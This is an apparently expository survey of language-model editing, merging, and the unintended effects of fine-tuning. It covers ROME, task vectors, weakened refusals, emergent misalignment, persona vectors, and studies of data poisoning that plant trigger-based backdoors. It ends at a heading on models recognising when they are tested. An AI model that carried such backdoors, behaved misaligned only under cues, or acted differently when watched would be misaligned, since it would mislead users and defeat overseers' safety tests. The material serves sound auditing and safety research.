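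Neither method can express everything the other can. Suppose a layer receives *x* and outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) points in the same direction as *x*. Retraining the layer's last matrix can rescale *F*(*x*) but not *x*, while linear steering after the layer rescales the sum. Neither alone can produce 2*x* + *F*(*x*), but together they can, by halving *F*(*x*) and then doubling the sum. Combining them helped only slightly in Adila and colleagues' experiments. Across nine pairings of model and test, their best combined method beat every alternative in three, by at most 0.6 points, and tied for first in two.

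The conversion also works in the other direction, from a trained adapter to a steering vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They multiplied each adapter by a strength *s* and measured how fast the activation at one layer changes as *s* rises from zero:

*h*(*s*) ≈ *h*(0) + *s* × (rate of change at *s* = 0)

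The steering vector is the average rate over many prompts. The approximation's error grows with *s*², and faster if the activation follows a strongly curved path as *s* changes.

Kunda and colleagues tested the styles singly and in every combination on three models. Steering at one layer with these vectors produced a requested style 42.6% of the time, compared with 27.4% for differences of averages. Most of that advantage came from one model. Adding the adapters to the weights of all layers did so 78.2% of the time. Some of that gap must come from steering only one layer, so the test doesn't show how much the conversion itself loses.

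### Replacing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one matrix. They first looked for where a model retrieves facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, and then used activation patching to restore one activation at a time from the run without noise.

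Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

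To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME then takes three steps:

1. It records the input to the last feed-forward matrix *W* at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random openings. This average is the key *k*.
2. It searches for an output *y* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The search uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts only *y* and leaves the weights alone.
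3. It solves for the smallest disturbance to *W* that turns *k* into *y*:

*W*′ = *W* + (*y* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u* · *k*), with *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*

*C* summarises the inputs that *W* receives on Wikipedia text, and makes *u* smaller in directions where ordinary inputs tend to be large. The change to *W* is rank-one, so ROME in effect adds a steering vector towards Paris when the input resembles "Space Needle".

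Such an edit can also change the outputs for other inputs. Suppose we leave out *C*, so that *u* = *k*, and *k* is (2, 1). If *Wk* is (3, 0) and *y* is (0, 4), the edit adds (−3, 4) to the output for the Space Needle. The output for an input at right angles to *k*, such as (1, −2), doesn't change. The output for another Seattle landmark with the input (1, 1) gets 3/5 of the change, and may move towards Paris too.

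Meng and colleagues therefore tested edits on paraphrases, where the new answer should appear, and on neighbouring subjects, where it shouldn't. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often the old answer remained more probable for neighbouring subjects.

| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to paraphrases | Old answer for neighbours |
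|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge as a limit that an edited model makes up plausible details to go with the new fact, as this one did with the vaccine.

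ROME handles one fact at a time. The same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) presented MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. At each layer, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

|(*W* + Δ)*K*(new) − *Y*(new)|² + λ × |(*W* + Δ)*K*(old) − *Y*(old)|²

The columns of *K* and *Y* are the keys and outputs of many facts. The first term rewards learning the new facts and the second rewards keeping the old ones, whereas ROME must satisfy its one new fact exactly. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT took about 9 hours to edit 10,000 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Edits by both methods work in one direction, so changing the answer to "Tim Cook is CEO of" does not change the answer to "The CEO of Apple is".

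### What happens after many edits

The early success rates were too high because the tests were too easy. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that researchers usually gave the model the correct answer's earlier tokens when testing the later ones, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Six editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time with these aids, but without them the average was 38.5% for Llama 2 7B on questions it had previously got wrong. Two of the six methods lowered this average, while ROME and MEMIT succeeded 58.5% and 55.2% of the time. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

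Facts change, so a user who relies on editing has to keep making edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits one by one to Llama 3 8B. Both MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000, and the model also lost general language ability. MEMIT still worked when it made all 10,000 edits in a single calculation. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the size of the weights. The worst-case size grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but with the logarithm of that number if each edit only tries to protect the earlier ones. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) adds that repeated edits distort the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly, and that general abilities depend on these directions.

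Liu and colleagues' own method keeps a running total of past keys, so adding edits one at a time gives the same result as calculating them all at once. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer 91.3% of the time, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrases and kept its original output for only 8.8% of unrelated CounterFact prompts, a figure that had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. On another dataset, ZsRE, it kept its original output for 37.2% of unrelated prompts after all the edits. The model still works, but many facts that nobody meant to edit may have changed.

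Other remedies also delay the collapse. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that two editing methods reached 20,000 edits with a normalisation step but collapsed immediately without it. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to find the few features involved in a fact and edits only those, which preserved general test scores through 3,000 edits. Neighbouring facts can be damaged even when general scores stay good, as the Qwen3 result shows. For facts that change often, putting the current ones in the prompt is probably safer.

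### Task vectors and merging

Instead of calculating a weight change, a user can take one from a model that someone has already fine-tuned. The difference between its weights and the original ones is called a task vector:

τ = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(original)

Adding τ to another copy of the original transfers the new skill, and subtracting it can weaken a skill. To merge several fine-tuned models, the user adds up their task vectors:

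*W*(merged) = *W*(original) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The scale λ plays the same role as steering strength. All the models must come from the same original, because otherwise weights at the same position in two matrices may have unrelated functions. Merging takes no training, and the merged model is no larger than the original.

Task vectors can cancel each other when added. Suppose a model has two weights. Fine-tuning for formal style changes them by (0.4, 0.1), and fine-tuning for Spanish changes them by (−0.4, 0.3). The sum is (0, 0.4), so the first weight returns to its original value and both skills lose whatever depended on changing it. A method called TIES is designed to prevent this. It drops the smallest changes, picks the sign whose changes have the larger total size for each weight, and discards changes with the opposite sign.

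Merged models still often lose skills. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group kept the loss on every task within 10%. Losses also varied between tasks. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on judging whether sentences are grammatical fell only from 86.1% to 82.5%, but accuracy on recognising questions with the same meaning fell from 88.0% to 63.2%.

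Cancelling signs explain these losses poorly. Cao and colleagues merged 28 pairs of models and found no significant correlation between lost accuracy and any of four measures of conflict between the weights, including the share of opposite signs. With so few pairs, they could have missed a weak link. The distance between the two models' activations on the same texts did predict the loss for four of the five merging methods. Anyone who has the weights can measure this distance before merging. When the researchers replaced the least compatible task in one group of eight, the worst loss fell from 71% to 18–19%.

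They also argue that the method hardly matters, because performance drops on the same tasks with all of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites contrary evidence that success depends on both the method and the other tasks in the merge. The method also mattered in Kunda and colleagues' test with three styles, where plain addition produced the requested style 78.2% of the time and TIES 60.9%.

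Merging adds little general ability. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merges of 2 to 12 publicly available versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Of six methods, only plain addition reliably beat both the original model and every version in the merge, usually by less than 1% averaged over 16 benchmarks. So merging is more useful for combining a few compatible changes, such as styles, than for improving a model overall.

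### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues use eight criteria to compare the main ways of changing a model. The table summarises their assessment, with difference-of-averages vectors representing steering.

| Criterion | Question | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the effect stable across similar inputs? | Mixed | Good | Good |
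| Generalisation | Does it carry over to new settings? | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Specificity | Does other behaviour stay the same? | Mixed | Poor | Good |
| Compute | Is it cheap to make and run? | Good | Poor, better with LoRA | Good |
| Data | Do a few examples suffice? | Good | Poor, better with LoRA | Good |
| Composability | Can users combine several changes? | Good | Difficult with LoRA | Mixed |
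| Usability | Is it easy to apply and check? | Good | Mature tools | Little evidence |
| Reversibility | Can users undo it? | Good | Poor | Good |

Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on earlier studies, not new experiments, and call them indicative. The evidence is most limited for usability, meaning how easily people can use steering, which they found too little research to assess properly. Researchers also rarely measure composability directly, but Kunda and colleagues did, and in their experiment weight changes combined much better than one-layer steering vectors.

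Ostermann and colleagues seem to rate steering too highly for specificity and reliability. They published their comparison in July 2026, before SteerScope and the study of 67 behaviours found extensive side effects. Braun's tests are also evidence against the high reliability rating.

For open-weight models, steering and fine-tuning differ less in reversibility than the table suggests. Researchers rarely test this because it seems obvious that switching off a hook or deleting a prompt is easier than untraining a model. But a user can also reload the original file, detach a LoRA adapter or subtract a task vector, and can apply an adapter at half strength by halving its scale. Fine-tuning is hard to undo mainly for someone who has only the changed weights and doesn't know which model they came from. Even then, some edits leave traces, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the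 rank-one form of ROME's changes to identify the edited layer.

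## Unintended effects of fine-tuning and how activations reveal them

Fine-tuning often changes behaviour that has nothing to do with the training examples. The model may lose skills or refuse fewer harmful requests. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, it may also misbehave on subjects those examples didn't cover. A user who has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare their activations, which sometimes reveals a change that ordinary tests miss.

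### Forgetting earlier skills

Forgetting happens when training a model on something new lowers its score on an earlier skill. The new training changes weights that the old skill also depends on, and the training data contain no examples that would penalise the damage.

LoRA often limits forgetting because it restricts how the weights can change. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small and much older model, on several classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA also learned less, and its final average accuracy over all tasks was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found that Llama 2 7B got worse at common-sense questions after training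 on mathematics, and that LoRA reduced this decline.

LoRA doesn't always help, though. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered scores on unrelated tests by an average of 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training set. LoRA lowered them more, including drops of 11.1 and 14.1 points on a test of following precise instructions. The paper also tested replay, which mixes general text into the new data. This raised scores on the unrelated tests by only about half a point with the smaller training set, and the model lost some of its new medical knowledge.

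### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Some users remove this behaviour on purpose, but fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken it by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The training data came from five harmless datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and one each of coding instructions, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples.

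After training on the two general datasets, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. After training on the coding instructions, it rose by 15. Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven main models. The maths and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, but maths training weakened them in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. The table shows five of the models and includes only the versions whose rate of answering harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

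| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | not tested |

Luck matters too. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

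A model that answers more harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and refuse less. To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured

separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless ones) / spread of the scores

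If the averages are 6 and −4 and the spread is 2, the separation is 5. If fine-tuning lowers the first average to 1 and raises the spread to 2.5, the separation falls to 2, or 40% of the original.

At the last token of the request, the probes kept between 97% and 113% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests in every version, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, at the last of the markers that open the model's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation there, while the others kept 87%. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model then answered had moved furthest.

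So probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations. This doesn't show that the models used that information, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about what causes the weaker refusals. The probes were less accurate on requests from other sources, where the versions with weaker refusals kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the start of the answer.

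### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws and didn't warn about them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

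*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, users requested the flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that flawed code is harmful to train on when it implies that the assistant has bad intentions.

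In these experiments, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

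### Replications on open-weight models

Fine-tuning on insecure code has a weak effect on most open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding on GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models that found misalignment rates well under 1%.

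Fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment much more effectively than fine-tuning on code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of 27% to 35% for medical, financial and sports advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became more misaligned. Part of the difference between code and medical advice is due to the test, since many of its questions concern harm and safety, which is close to what the medical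 data taught.

Researchers disagree on whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation with size of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items that excluded the subject of the training data. For each kind they computed

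shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40% gives a shift of 0.25, because 20 points is a quarter of the 80 points between 20% and 100%. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8's shift may be so small because, given the model's unusual design, LoRA changed the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

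The eight standard questions from the original experiment miss some of these changes. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one dataset of bad maths answers produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

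### Comparing activations to find the cause

Model diffing runs the same texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compares the activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used it at OpenAI to study GPT-4o. They passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

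The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others represent sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so strengthening that character lowers the loss, and the model also takes on the character's other habits.

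Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern in open-weight models. Training on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusals and for being an assistant. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than in any of the fine-tuned models. But most of the features that changed were unrelated to misalignment, and a large change in a feature did not predict a large effect when steering with it. Only about a fifth of the hand-picked candidate features had any effect when used for steering.

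The character explanation is also incomplete. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web pages that strongly activated these features, such as stories about villains, but this did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages did change behaviour, so the form of the data matters as well as its content. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence of any stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

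### Remedies that can hide the problem

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every five steps and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, the last aligned copy had at least 90% of the coding skill. In models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no aligned copy had learned that much of the task.

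Retraining on good examples also seems to reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to almost zero with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* reported a similarly fast recovery but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

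A model that passes the standard questions may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as Python strings. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison. The model responded normally to a user who said "Hey I feel bored" on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

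Following the insecure code with training on 10,000 ordinary answers reduced the effect much further. The rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden effects after both remedies in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

In inoculation prompting, each training example that shows bad behaviour includes an instruction asking for it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction. The instruction can then trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, together with an instruction to answer falsely. When the prompt included that instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself.

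### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method requires only a written description of the trait. A language model uses this description to write some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector *v* is the difference between its average activations in the two cases, as in ordinary steering.

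To see whether fine-tuning has strengthened the trait, the user records activations on the same prompts before and after training and computes

shift along the trait = (average *h* after − average *h* before) · *v* / |*v*|

Chen and colleagues found that models that moved further along a persona vector during fine-tuning showed more of the trait in their answers. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such measurements can give early warning of misalignment. Their toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers didn't appear until the share of bad examples was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

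Persona vectors can also limit unintended changes in a model's traits. In preventative steering, the user adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait that the training examples encourage, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using training data that displayed either flattery or invented facts. Before training, the models scored 4% to 34% for the trait. After fine-tuning without steering, they scored 89% to 100%. The table shows the effect of steering at a strength of 3. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that succeeded.

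| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmful requests, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flattery | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented facts | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flattery | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Invented facts | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Flattery | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Invented facts | 70% | 91% | 6% |

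Steering hardly changed general knowledge, with MMLU scores staying within 2.1 points in every series of tests. It reduced flattery substantially only in Llama and reduced invented facts only modestly. In the tests on invented facts, steering affected refusals most, probably because it prevented some of the damage that the training data did to them. In the flattery tests, however, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 59% of unsafe prompts instead of 42% on another safety test. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

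### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a single subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, some had been trained to give risky financial advice, and one had been trained on lists of numbers that led it to express a love of cats. For each model, they ran 10,000 random web texts through the original and fine-tuned versions, computed the differences between the two versions' middle-layer activations, and averaged these across texts at each of the first five token positions.

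They interpreted these averages in two ways. The first used Patchscope, a relative of the logit lens. It inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training subject. The second way was to add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

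An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases with these results and five questions to the models, compared with 39% with 50 questions but without the results. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking whatever the text. When they removed the trace, predictions on the training data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

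This makes specially trained test models easier to audit than ordinary ones. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data for the false facts with an equal amount of web text, the agent usually failed to identify even the general subject. A tool that finds what a narrowly trained model is hiding may therefore do much worse on a model whose faults arose from varied data. But someone who downloads a narrowly fine-tuned model with no description of its data can use the trace to learn quickly what the model was for.

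### Poisoned data and downloaded adapters

A downloaded dataset or adapter can give a model behaviour that the user doesn't want, either by accident or because someone put it there. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a name. Nobody can check an adapter by reading its millions of numbers, and ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

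Reading a dataset isn't enough to catch its unintended effects. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters catch openly harmful examples but miss harmless-looking ones that weaken refusals. Testing part of a dataset on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with no visible effect can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples.

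In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3 8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In a dataset of fixed size, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists had been written under the German instruction, and disappeared when all of them had.

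The likely reason is that the poisoned examples always combine the task, here writing lists of numbers, with the name Michael. Training can link the German to either and tends to choose the task. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the model learns:

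share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *q* the similarity of their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

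The formula doesn't cover every case. For example, Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Qwen3 8B, trained on examples of cheating with an inoculation prompt, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, and 15.7% when 80% of the examples were clean. All the language models in these experiments were small and nearly all the runs used LoRA, so it is unclear how large the risk is for larger models or other training methods.

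### Checks before and after fine-tuning

A careful user can catch many of these problems, but each check misses some. Most checks compare the fine-tuned model with the original, so the user should record the original's results first.

| Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Before: filter the data and read a sample | Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, and poison with no visible sign |
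| Before: do a short trial run on the complete mixture of data | Changes that appear later in training, and backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| After: repeat tests of general skills | Lost skills that the tests don't cover |
| After: send harmful requests and count refusals | Misbehaviour on innocent questions, and types of request outside the test |
| After: ask open questions on many subjects | Misbehaviour that needs a cue from the training data |
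| After: repeat those questions in the style of the training data | Triggers that the user doesn't think of |
| After: apply the original model's probe for harmful requests at the start of the answer | Anything other than weaker refusals |
| After: measure the shift along persona vectors | Traits for which the user has no vector |
| After: compare activations on unrelated text | Effects of varied training data |

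The surveying firm from the fine-tuning example would ask its open questions both plainly and in the form of inspectors' notes. For only $2 to $9, it could also train a second adapter on the same notes, paired with reports it has checked especially carefully. If both adapters weaken refusals equally, the cause is probably fine-tuning itself and not errors in the reports.

Someone who downloads an adapter can't check its training data, but can easily compare the adapted model with the original by switching the adapter off. The activation checks work the same way as for an adapter they trained themselves.

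Detecting rare misbehaviour requires many answers. Dubiński and colleagues' retrained model still gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.41%. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones about 66% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 2%, but only if the prompts include the coding cue.

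## What outsiders can learn about a model from its weights

Recording a model's activations requires its weights. With a closed model, only the developer can record them, and outsiders have to judge the model by what it writes.

### What researchers do with open weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how published papers use open weights. They chose eight model families released between 2019 and April 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, mainly for popularity and test scores. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, and kept those that used the model in a way that requires weights. This left 258 of 557 papers, including a few duplicates. Some papers used weights in several ways, so the shares for the different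 uses add up to more than 100%.

| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Analyse weights, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink the model, for instance by quantization | 27% |
| Modification | Change the model in other ways, such as speeding up attention | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extend the model's general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% |
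| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how well the model runs on particular chips | 1% |

Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used these models in 129 of the papers, always by prompting and never by fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, which let customers see the loss and token accuracy during training but nothing inside the model.

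The study's design explains part of this contrast. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the sample can't show how much research on open-weight models needs the weights. The result for closed models is more informative because the study included every paper that used them, whatever the method. Even so, the researchers who used closed models may not have wanted more access, since prompting and a fine-tuning service are enough for some questions. For example, researchers fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 1 and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3, and discovered that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

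The sample also excludes unpublished company work and research on models released after April 2024. A count of papers is a poor measure of how much the research contributed.

### Questions that require a model's internals

Anyone with a model's weights can see the probability it gives to any word, as well as its internal states. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 were the last closed models known to let users look up the probability of any word they chose. No closed model is known to give outsiders its internal states.

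Outsiders with this access can test whether a model holds information that doesn't appear in its output. For instance, activation oracles identified secret words that models had learned never to say. Cao and colleagues' probes still detected harmful requests in models whose refusals had weakened.

Outsiders can also test whether a behaviour has an identifiable internal cause. For instance, Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B and showed that a single feature can produce misaligned answers. Showing that the feature normally produces such answers would also require removing it.

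Another question is whether a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. A safety test predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way during the test.

### Evaluation awareness in open-weight models

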